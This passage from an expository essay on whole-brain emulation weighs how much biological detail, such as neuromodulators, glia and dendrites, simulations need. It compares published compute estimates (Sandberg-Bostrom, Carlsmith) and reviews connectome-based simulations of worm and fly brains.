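A neuromodulator can change how neurons behave without adding or removing any synapses. It binds to receptors that set off reactions inside a neuron, and these change how easily certain ion channels open or how much transmitter the neuron releases. A cell that needed strong input to fire may then fire in bursts on its own, and a connection that had little effect on the receiving cell may begin to control it.

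The details can be simpler than the number of chemicals suggests. In 2000 and 2001 Andrew Swensen and Eve Marder reported that five peptides and a drug that imitates acetylcholine all switch on the same current in the crab's neurons. The effects on the rhythm differ largely because each chemical acts on a different set of cells. A modeller can therefore add one current to the Hodgkin–Huxley equation:

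$$I_{\text{mod}} = g_{\text{mod}}(c)\,m(u)\,(u - E_{\text{mod}})$$

Here $c$ is the concentration of the chemical, and $g_{\text{mod}}$ is zero in cells without the receptor. The other symbols mean the same as in the original equation. The model then needs the concentration of each chemical and a list of the cells that respond to it, but none of the reactions in between.

Neuromodulation is therefore a strong objection to simulations that use only a connectome, which doesn't show receptors or the concentrations of neuromodulators. The problem extends beyond crabs, since in the worm *C. elegans* neuropeptides also carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. Neuromodulation is a much weaker argument that simulations need more computing power, at least where a model can replace a whole chain of reactions with one current.

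### Different parameters, same rhythm

A modeller of the crab's ganglion still has to choose the strength of every current and synapse. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder tested how precise those choices have to be. They reduced the pyloric circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, with five or six versions of each neuron and five or six possible strengths for each synapse. They simulated every combination, about 20 million circuits.

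About a fifth of the circuits produced something like a pyloric rhythm, and about 450,000, or 2% of the total, matched recordings from real animals on every measure the researchers used. Some of these had very different synapses and currents but almost indistinguishable rhythms. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder found that real crabs vary too, with the strength of some currents in the same identified neuron differing two- to fourfold between animals.

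The LIF neuron shows in miniature how this can happen. Its first spike comes at $\tau \ln\frac{RI}{RI - \theta}$, where $\theta$ is the threshold above rest. Two neurons with a threshold of 15 mV can have different properties and still spike at the same moment:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant $\tau$ | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| Steady input $RI$ | 20 mV | 30 mV |
| First spike | 28 ms | 28 ms |
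| First spike with 20% less input | 55 ms | 39 ms |

Someone who saw only the first spike could not tell A from B. The difference appears when the input changes.

The result of Prinz and colleagues is encouraging for anyone who wants a working circuit, because many solutions exist and a modeller needs to find only one. Exact molecular measurements may be unnecessary if the modeller can adjust a simulation until it behaves properly. But 98% of the circuits failed the full test, so the values can't be arbitrary. Averaging measurements from many animals is also risky, because Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that a model neuron with the average of several working sets of values may not work.

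The same result is a problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular brain, because normal behaviour doesn't reveal which of the many possible sets of values that brain has. A copy with the wrong set could match the brain for a while and then respond differently to a drug, a fever or a new experience. There is some evidence for this concern in crabs, whose pyloric rhythms look alike at ordinary temperatures but break down in different ways when the water gets too warm. To choose between models that fit equally well, researchers would need to disturb the brain and record its response, or measure the values directly.

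### Quantum proposals

The most radical claim about molecules in the brain is that they carry out quantum computation. Since the 1990s the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have argued that consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes that give cells their shape. Penrose holds that this process does things no computer can. If he is right, no ordinary simulation could reproduce it, however detailed. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that collisions and electrical forces from nearby particles would destroy such states within $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-13}$ seconds, whereas a spike takes about $10^{-3}$ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different quantum state from the one in their theory. They calculated that theirs would last $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$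 seconds, and suggested that ordered water and other shielding could extend this to the timescale of neural activity. In 2024 a group at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that the anaesthetic acts partly on microtubules, which it could do without quantum computation. No experiment has shown neurons computing with quantum states, and few neuroscientists think a brain simulation needs to include them.

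## How much more computing would the missing biology require?

Critics who say that brain simulation would need far more computing if it included the missing biology usually have two estimates in mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about $10^{14}$ calculations a second, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated it at about $2 \times 10^{16}$.

### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's synapses

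Moravec started from the retina because he had programmed robots to do some of the same work. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reconstructs the calculation. About a million ganglion cells send the retina's output to the brain. Moravec assumed that each one reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the scene, a job that took his robot-vision programs about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate images at about ten a second, so the retina needs

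$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ calculations per second.}$$

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and got $10^{14}$.

Neuroscientists now know that the retina does more than this, such as anticipating motion and suppressing vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Carlsmith estimated that two recent neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells from natural images would need $10^{13}$ and $10^{14}$ FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling up to the brain gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. He gives these figures little weight, partly because the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and has few feedback connections.

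In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second for the brain. His number of connections may be up to ten times too low. His rate is much too high if each calculation stands for a spike, because neurons probably average one spike a second or less. With 10,000 connections per neuron and one spike a second, his method gives $10^{15}$ calculations per second, a twentieth of his estimate.

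He also allowed for some of the biology that critics accuse him of ignoring. His 2005 upper figure of $10^{19}$ for simulating a particular personality included 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to account for nonlinear dendrites.

Counting every protein as a processor, as Thagard proposes, would raise the total much further, but it's unclear how far. Sandberg and Bostrom convert his argument to $10^{23}$ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith converts it to $10^{21}$. In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion proteins by 100 billion neurons and gets $10^{17}$, but the correct product is $10^{20}$.

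Counting parts is a poor way to measure computing power. Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second on 8-bit numbers. It has 80 billion transistors and runs at almost two billion cycles a second, so counting every transistor as a processor would give more than $10^{20}$ operations a second.

### A price for each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom took a more systematic approach. They defined eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum states, and estimated what a real-time emulation of a human brain would need at most of them. Each estimate multiplies the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second:

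| Level | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s in their table | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | $10^{15}$ synapses | $10$ | $10^3$ | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | $10^{15}$ compartments | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome (concentrations of small molecules) | $10^{18}$ | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^6$ |
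| 7. Proteome (amounts of each protein) | $10^{19}$ | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^7$ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | $10^{20}$ | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^8$ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes within the cell | $10^{21}$ | $10^3$ | $10^6$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^9$ |
| 10. Single molecules | $10^{25}$ | $10^3$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |

Two of the totals look wrong. The factors for the spiking network multiply to $10^{19}$, not $10^{18}$, as Carlsmith also points out. The electrophysiology total seems to be ten times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating one compartment for a millisecond takes 1,000 operations, which fits Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. But to get the operations per second, they multiply by 10,000 instead of by the 1,000 milliseconds in a second. The corrected total is $10^{21}$. An appendix to their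 roadmap gives only $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ for a very similar model, apparently because it counts the 1,200 operations only once a second.

With both corrections, going from point neurons to compartments multiplies the computing required by 100, whereas the published table implies a factor of 10,000. The increase is fairly small because the spiking network already requires computing for every synapse in every millisecond. Memory requirements hardly change between the two levels.

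The workshop participants who favoured levels 4 to 6 were therefore accepting published estimates that range from $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulations might need more detail than later ones, because their builders wouldn't yet know what they could leave out.

A tenfold increase in the computing required matters less the faster computers improve. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. At those rates, needing a thousand times more computing means waiting another 11 or 19 years. But at the faster rate, $1 million should have bought enough computing for a spiking network by 2019, and it did not. By Carlsmith's figures, a chip with $10^{14}$ FLOP/s cost about $10,000 in 2020, so $1 million bought roughly $10^{16}$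 FLOP/s, a hundredth of even the published requirement for a spiking network.

If critics are right that emulation needs orders of magnitude more computing, it might be delayed by a decade or two, or it might be out of reach permanently. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios in which progress in computing eventually levels off. He drew the required level of detail at random, centred on electrophysiology with a spread of about one level. Computers never became good enough in 20% of the scenarios, and this rose to 51% when he used a different set of historical data.

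### How often does a molecule need updating?

The metabolome estimate assumes that the computer updates every small molecule in every compartment 10,000 times a second. That rate suits spikes, but many metabolites change over seconds. With 10 updates a second, the same formula gives

$$10^{18} \times 10^3 \times 10 = 10^{22} \text{ FLOP/s,}$$

a thousandth of the published figure. This and the other adjustments below are illustrative arithmetic, not published estimates.

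A thousand operations per update also seems high for one concentration, since the CaMKII equation in the previous section takes about ten. With ten operations per update and 10 updates a second, the estimate for the metabolome would fall to $10^{20}$, less than the corrected figure for the electrical model that the metabolome is supposed to extend.

However, some chemicals, such as calcium near an open channel and neurotransmitter in a synapse, can rise and fall within about a millisecond. Suppose that 5 of the 100 metabolites in each compartment keep the original 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second. Those five need $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP/s, about fifty times as much as the other 95 combined at 10 updates a second. A modeller therefore saves a lot of computing only by identifying the fast chemicals and keeping their number small.

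Diffusion can also force frequent updates. Dividing the brain's volume by $10^{16}$ compartments gives pieces about half a micrometre across. The simplest way to calculate diffusion between pieces of width $\Delta x$ becomes unstable unless the time step is shorter than about

$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta x^2}{6D},$$

where $D$ measures how fast the molecule spreads. For a small molecule with $D = 200$ square micrometres per second, the limit is about 0.2 milliseconds, or 5,000 updates a second. That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption, even if the molecule's average concentration changes slowly. Other numerical methods allow longer steps. A modeller could also merge neighbouring compartments, since a molecule that spreads between them so quickly will have nearly the same concentration in both.

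Storing the concentrations takes a million terabytes of memory, whether they are updated 10 times a second or 10,000.

### The cost of adding glia

Sandberg and Bostrom expected that simulating glia as finely as neurons would increase storage at least tenfold but computing by much less, because calcium levels in glia change slowly, over seconds. If glia had ten times as many compartments as neurons and needed updating a thousandth as often, they would add 1% to the computing.

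The total depends far more on how finely the model divides each astrocyte than on the number of astrocytes. These three versions all assume 10 updates a second:

| Illustrative model of glia | Parts | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables for each of 10 billion astrocytes | $10^{11}$ | $10$ | $10^{13}$ |
| 10 variables at each of $10^{15}$ contacts with synapses | $10^{16}$ | $10$ | $10^{18}$ |
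| 10 times as many compartments as the neurons have | $10^{16}$ | $10^3$ | $10^{20}$ |

The first version requires almost no extra computing. The second adds 10% to the corrected total for a spiking network and, if each variable takes a byte, more than doubles the memory the network needs. Some astrocyte processes respond to neurons within about 120 milliseconds, according to work that Carlsmith cites. Updating everything 100 times a second to follow them would multiply all three totals by ten.

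### A budget for doing what the brain does

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to copy the brain's internal workings. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, instead asked in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. He compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only one bridge to learn from. Studying it could show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design could use fewer.

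His main method counts the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect a task only by changing what the neuron sends to other cells, so a model can leave out the process if it still gets those signals right. For synapses, the calculation is

$$(10^{14}\text{–}10^{15}\ \text{synapses}) \times (0.1\text{–}1\ \text{spikes per second}) \times (1\text{–}100\ \text{FLOP}) = 10^{13}\text{–}10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s.}$$

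The main evidence for the low firing rate is the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The minimum of one operation per spike covers adding the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, while the maximum of 100 allows for details such as how a synaptic current rises and fades.

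Carlsmith then estimates the computation needed to determine when neurons fire. Modeling every neuron in the brain as a very simple unit updated 100 times a second would take $10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Izhikevich's two-variable model would take about $10^{15}$, and a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model about $10^{17}$. He adds 1 to 100 operations per synaptic spike for learning. The totals fall in roughly the same range, so he keeps $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s as his overall estimate. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they need more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%.

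These estimates are informed guesses. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but warns that they weren't representative and may have leaned towards low figures. He also noticed that their answers depended on where they placed the burden of proof. Some accept simple models until something shows that they fail, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows that a model can do without it. No experiment so far has forced either group to change its mind.

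### Counting spikes or counting milliseconds

Much of the gap between the two approaches comes from how they count computation and has little to do with biology. Sandberg and Bostrom count computation for every synapse in every millisecond, whether or not anything happens there. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. For a synapse that receives one spike a second, the first method gives a figure a thousand times higher.

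Carlsmith's way of counting works well for anything that simply fades between spikes. Suppose each spike adds 1 to a synaptic variable $s$, which then decays with time constant $\tau$. When the next spike arrives after a gap $\Delta t$, the computer can calculate

$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{old}}\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} + 1.$$

One update covers the whole silent period exactly, however long it was. The shortcut fails for NMDA receptors because their current depends on the voltage of the branch around them, which other synapses keep changing.

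Dendrites are therefore the main reason his estimate could be too low. One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei, suggested that a neuron's shape limits how much computing they add. Branches merge as they approach the cell body, so a neuron can't combine its inputs nonlinearly more times than it has inputs. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 operations to add them up and perhaps 10 for one nonlinear function, for a total of 1,010. Dividing the inputs among 10 nonlinear branches raises this only to 1,120. Even with one branch per input, the total rises by a factor of only about 11.

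That argument assumes that the model processes every input at every step. If it processes an input only when that input spikes, and each of the 1,000 inputs spikes once a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. The point neuron then needs about 11 operations per millisecond, including those for its nonlinear function. Adding 100 branches that must each be recalculated every millisecond raises this about a hundredfold, to 1,100. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

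### Three prices for the same neuron

Carlsmith's strongest evidence for a much larger figure is the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate a rat neuron. For each millisecond of simulated time, its first layer combines 1,278 inputs over a window of 35 steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. With additions included, the network needs about $2 \times 10^7$ operations per millisecond, or $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s for one cell. Giving each of 100 billion neurons its own network would take $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

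That figure falls sharply with a better-designed imitation. Branch-ELM, the model by Spieler and colleagues, has about 8,000 parameters. If it uses each one for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it needs about 16,000 operations:

| Model of the layer 5 neuron | Operations per millisecond | FLOP/s for $10^{11}$ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed compartmental model | about $10^{10}$ | $10^{24}$ |
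| Seven-layer network | $2 \times 10^7$ | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Branch-ELM | about $1.6 \times 10^4$ | about $2 \times 10^{18}$ |

The first row is a very loose estimate by Carlsmith, based on how much faster the seven-layer network ran than the original model. The two networks in the other rows predict that model's spikes about equally well, so the computing needed to simulate the same neuron varies by a factor of about a million depending on the method.

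All three totals are also too high for a real brain, because they treat every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and usually have about four short dendrites. Running 16 billion copies of Branch-ELM would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. This is still several times the top of Carlsmith's range, but thousands of times below the figure that makes modeling single neurons look infeasible.

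Simulating a component can thus take far more computing than the component contributes. For example, the figure of $10^{43}$ FLOP/s for simulating single molecules would be nearly as high for a brain-sized piece of any other wet tissue, because it is the computing needed to track molecules.

### Slow, diffuse and infrequent signals

Carlsmith accepts that glia and neuromodulators affect what the brain can do. For three main reasons, he doubts that they add much to a computing estimate that already covers spikes and learning.

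How much computing chemical signals require depends partly on their speed, spatial precision and frequency. Chemicals take time to diffuse, and most neuropeptides act through receptors that set off slow reactions inside the cell. A signal that reaches thousands of cells together takes less computing than thousands of separate messages. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide, and a cell that makes oxytocin releases one packet every few seconds.

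An illustrative calculation supports him on diffuse chemicals. Divide the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide, about half the distance at which neurons could detect dopamine in the simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite. There are about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ cubes. Tracking 200 chemicals in each, with 10 operations per update and 20 updates a second, takes

$$1.4 \times 10^{12} \times 200 \times 10 \times 20 \approx 6 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP/s.}$$

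This estimate is 60 times Carlsmith's central figure but within his range. It is less than 1% of the corrected total for a spiking network, and it leaves out the reactions that each chemical triggers inside neurons.

Carlsmith estimates how much computing glia might add partly from their number and energy use. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if the average glial cell needed as much computing as the average neuron, the total would at most roughly double. One study he cites estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's computing, it would be odd for neurons to have evolved to use so much more energy.

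This reasoning is weaker for astrocytes that treat each synapse separately, because enough contacts could require a lot of computing even if each is updated slowly. Carlsmith notes that astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse and may have more connections than neurons do. In the earlier table, ten variables at every contact came to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, ten times the top of his range.

Electrical synapses, through which current flows directly between neurons, are much rarer than chemical synapses, but a simulation may have to update them at every step. If it updates them 1,000 times a second and chemical synapses once a second, electrical synapses would need more computing unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out of his estimate mainly because most neuroscientists treat them as minor.

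Eve Marder, who worked on the crab experiments described in the previous section, warned him more generally that fast and slow processes constantly interact in the animal. She said neuroscientists separate them partly because of the limits of their experiments and computers. A modeller who freezes all the slow variables may simulate one second of activity correctly but get the next hour wrong.

Her warning is a good reason to include slow processes, but it doesn't show that they need much computing. A simulation can update a slow variable ten times a second and use the latest value at every step of a faster equation. Slow changes that depend on fast events are harder. Some synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes depending on the order of two spikes that arrived a few milliseconds apart. A simulation has to track the timing of those spikes to the millisecond, even though the synapse changes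 slowly.

### A limit from the brain's energy supply

Physics offers a rough check on the largest estimates. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

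$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second.}$$

Carlsmith quotes a 2016 paper in which Sandberg calculated $1.6 \times 10^{22}$. Sandberg used $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit, which is less than half the value the formula gives.

If one floating-point operation can reproduce the effect of one erased bit, about $10^{22}$ FLOP/s would be enough for anything the brain does. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that the brain's tasks need more computing than this sort of limit allows, though he doesn't think the argument is airtight. The limit doesn't apply to reversible operations, which erase nothing. A computer might also need many operations for each erased bit, since it may have to calculate what the tissue does physically.

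The real brain probably operates far below the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use $10^5$ to $10^8$ times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for the information they handle. Dividing the limit by those factors gives $7 \times 10^{13}$ to $7 \times 10^{16}$ bits per second. These figures fall within Carlsmith's range, but the agreement may be a coincidence because bits and FLOPs are different units.

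Landauer's limit does not reduce the computing power needed for a faithful copy. If a copy had to track every metabolite 10,000 times a second, it would need $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, however little of that activity was computation. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation also used far more energy than a biological brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production.

### Today's machines and the memory problem

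As of late 2026, processing speed is no longer the obvious obstacle at the simpler levels. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the top-ranked supercomputer in the world at the end of 2025, with about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s on high-precision numbers. AI companies have more computing power at low precision. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips that can perform about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Companies have since built larger clusters with faster chips, and the biggest probably exceed $10^{21}$ operations a second. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough for synaptic signals, though a detailed electrical model may need more.

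| Requirement | FLOP/s | Share of a 100,000-chip H100 cluster's peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | $10^{15}$ | half of one chip |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | $10^{17}$ | 0.05% |
| Spiking network, corrected | $10^{19}$ | 5% |
| Electrophysiology, corrected | $10^{21}$ | 5 times the cluster |
| Metabolome, as published | $10^{25}$ | 50,000 times the cluster |

Peak speed overstates how fast these chips would run a brain simulation, because they reach it only on large, regular matrix multiplications. A brain simulation spends much of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory and passing spikes between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the connections between processors. They add that most models still leave out neuromodulation, so a more complete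 simulation would need more memory than current ones do.

Reading memory would slow a simulation on the H100 cluster more than calculation would. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the cluster has 8,000 terabytes, the amount Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a spiking network. But a chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory once. A simulation that visited every synapse every millisecond would therefore run at least 24 times slower than a real brain, even though the calculations would use only 5% of the cluster's peak speed.

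Visiting only the synapses that receive spikes avoids this, but it shifts the load to the network. If 100 billion neurons each spike once a second, and every spike has to reach 10,000 synapses on different chips, the network has to carry $10^{15}$ messages a second. If each message needs 5 bytes to identify the neuron that fired, every chip has to receive 50 gigabytes a second, the full capacity of a typical network link for one H100. Placing connected neurons on the same chip would reduce the traffic considerably, much as the brain limits its own traffic by keeping most connections short.

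Chemical detail makes the memory problem much worse. The metabolome level needs a million terabytes, the memory of 125 such clusters, just to hold one byte for each concentration. Updating the slow molecules less often could reduce the processing to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, which one cluster could supply at peak speed, but the simulation would still need the memory of all 125.

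## What do simulations of worm, fish and fly brains show about the detail needed?

Small brains avoid these hardware limits. A modern laptop can comfortably run a simple model of a whole insect brain, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). By 2025 researchers had also mapped the complete wiring of nine worms and two fruit flies. If a simulation of one of these animals behaves wrongly, the cause is unlikely to be a slow computer or an unknown connection, so the modeller can look at what else the simulation leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, and using the data to find out which details an emulation needs before anyone pays to emulate a mammal.

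The test is imperfect because the fly maps leave out electrical synapses, and the animal in an experiment is usually not the one whose brain the researchers mapped.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and critics of brain emulation point out that nobody has produced a convincing digital worm since. In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the wiring with models of ion channels and of the worm's body. BAAIWorm, a later model from China, crawls in a closed loop, with the body's movements feeding back to the simulated neurons. Schons describes the behaviour of these models as limited and often inaccurate, though he adds that neither project had much money. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates only a core set of neurons that control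 forward and backward crawling. Without input, the network settles into a state that favours forward movement.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested directly how well the wiring predicts activity. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow when their calcium rises. In 113 animals, they stimulated one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 6% of these met their strict standard for a functional connection, and many pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

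The researchers then simulated the same experiment. Their model based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses, and used gene expression to determine whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the predictions of response size had an $R^2$ below zero, which means they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

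Part of the problem was that synapse counts are a poor guide to a connection's strength and sign. When Randi and colleagues fitted strength and sign to their measurements, without adding connections, the agreement improved but was still poor. Agreement was also better, though still poor, in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and some other chemicals in the usual way, because these worms had lost signals that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

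One neuron, RID, makes only a few weak synapses and seems to signal mainly with neuropeptides. When the researchers stimulated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, though the wiring suggested they would not. In the mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but reliably lacked one in the mutants. These signals travelled about as fast as the others, in some cases in less than a second, so the usual view of neuropeptides as a slow background influence is incomplete, at least in the worm. Randi and colleagues note that peptides have to diffuse to their targets, which may work unusually well in such a small animal.

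Their measurements have limits too. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes had made them sluggish, with an average crawling speed of 0.02 millimetres a second instead of 0.15. Responses also varied from trial to trial and between animals. The simulation used standard guesses for the neurons' electrical properties, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### A second network made of peptides

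Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped the signals that the wiring diagram leaves out. They counted one neuron as connected to another if the first makes a neuropeptide and the second has a matching receptor. They took the matches from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations. They identified which neurons make each peptide and receptor from measurements of which genes each type of neuron has switched on.

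They also had to decide how far a peptide can travel. Limiting signals to neurons that touch each other didn't work, because 21 of the 23 receptors they checked appeared on at least one neuron that touched no source of the matching peptide. So they allowed signals between neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle or, in a looser version, in the same region of the body.

| Network | Share of possible connections present |
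|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% |
| Neuropeptides, same bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, same body region | 44% |

Even the stricter version links about 31,000 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, while synapses link about 2,300. About two thirds of the pairs with a synapse also have a possible peptide link. The map shows which neurons could signal to each other, but many of these links may be weak or rarely used.

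The peptide network is 14 times as dense as the synaptic one, but as with the diffuse chemicals in the previous section, a modeller can track a few hundred concentrations in each small region instead of 31,000 separate links. The 20 updates a second assumed in that section would be fast enough for most of the signals that Randi and colleagues measured. It is harder to find out how much of each peptide a neuron releases, when it releases it, and how the peptide affects the neurons that receive it. Worm models still often omit these signals. For example, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 simulation study, acknowledges that its model has none.

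### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The best results for simple neurons come from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as LIF neurons. All of them had the same settings, including a threshold 7 mV above rest and a time constant of 20 ms. The neurons differed only in their connections. When neuron $j$ fires, its effect on neuron $i$ is proportional to

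$$w_{ji} = W\,s_j\,n_{ji},$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the connectome, and $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the neurotransmitter that $j$ probably uses excites or inhibits. $W$ is a single constant for the whole brain and the only number the researchers adjusted. Mineault says they fitted it by trial and error.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100. The result therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring, not just on having a large network of LIF neurons.

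They then tested the model on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis:

| Model's prediction | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stays silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. A fairer measure is how well the model identified the 14 types that did trigger the movement. It found 10 of them and raised only one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

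Some of the successful predictions were surprising. A group of taste neurons called Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that their activity attracts flies. In the model they inhibited feeding, though not enough to stop it when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite this neuron, and recordings confirmed it. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel most of the second group's effect.

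The model's failures also help show which details matter. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits the feeding circuit. In a living fly, that second neuron is probably active all the time, so silencing it lets the feeding circuit become active. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting the second neuron changes nothing. A modeller could fix this by giving some neurons a steady background input, which would take almost no extra computing.

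A second neuron type, Usnea, matters a great deal for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides. When they reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies responded as if the neuron had been silenced. The signal missing from the model was chemical, as it was in the worm.

### Learning to see with the fly's wiring

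Shiu's model needs almost no fitting, but it can't predict much about timing, because it gives all neurons the same electrical properties and real neurons differ. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used a learning algorithm to fit those properties. Their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and how many synapses each connection has. The algorithm had to fit the remaining 734 numbers, such as the time constant of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

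The researchers set those numbers by training the model to work out the direction and speed of movement in video clips, without using any recordings from a fly. They trained 50 versions from different starting points, compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies, and found good agreement. Some neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker, and the typical response across the ten models was right for all 32 neuron types whose preference was known from experiments. In the models, the cells called T4 and T5 detected motion, as they do in the fly, and the neurons feeding into them didn't respond to direction.

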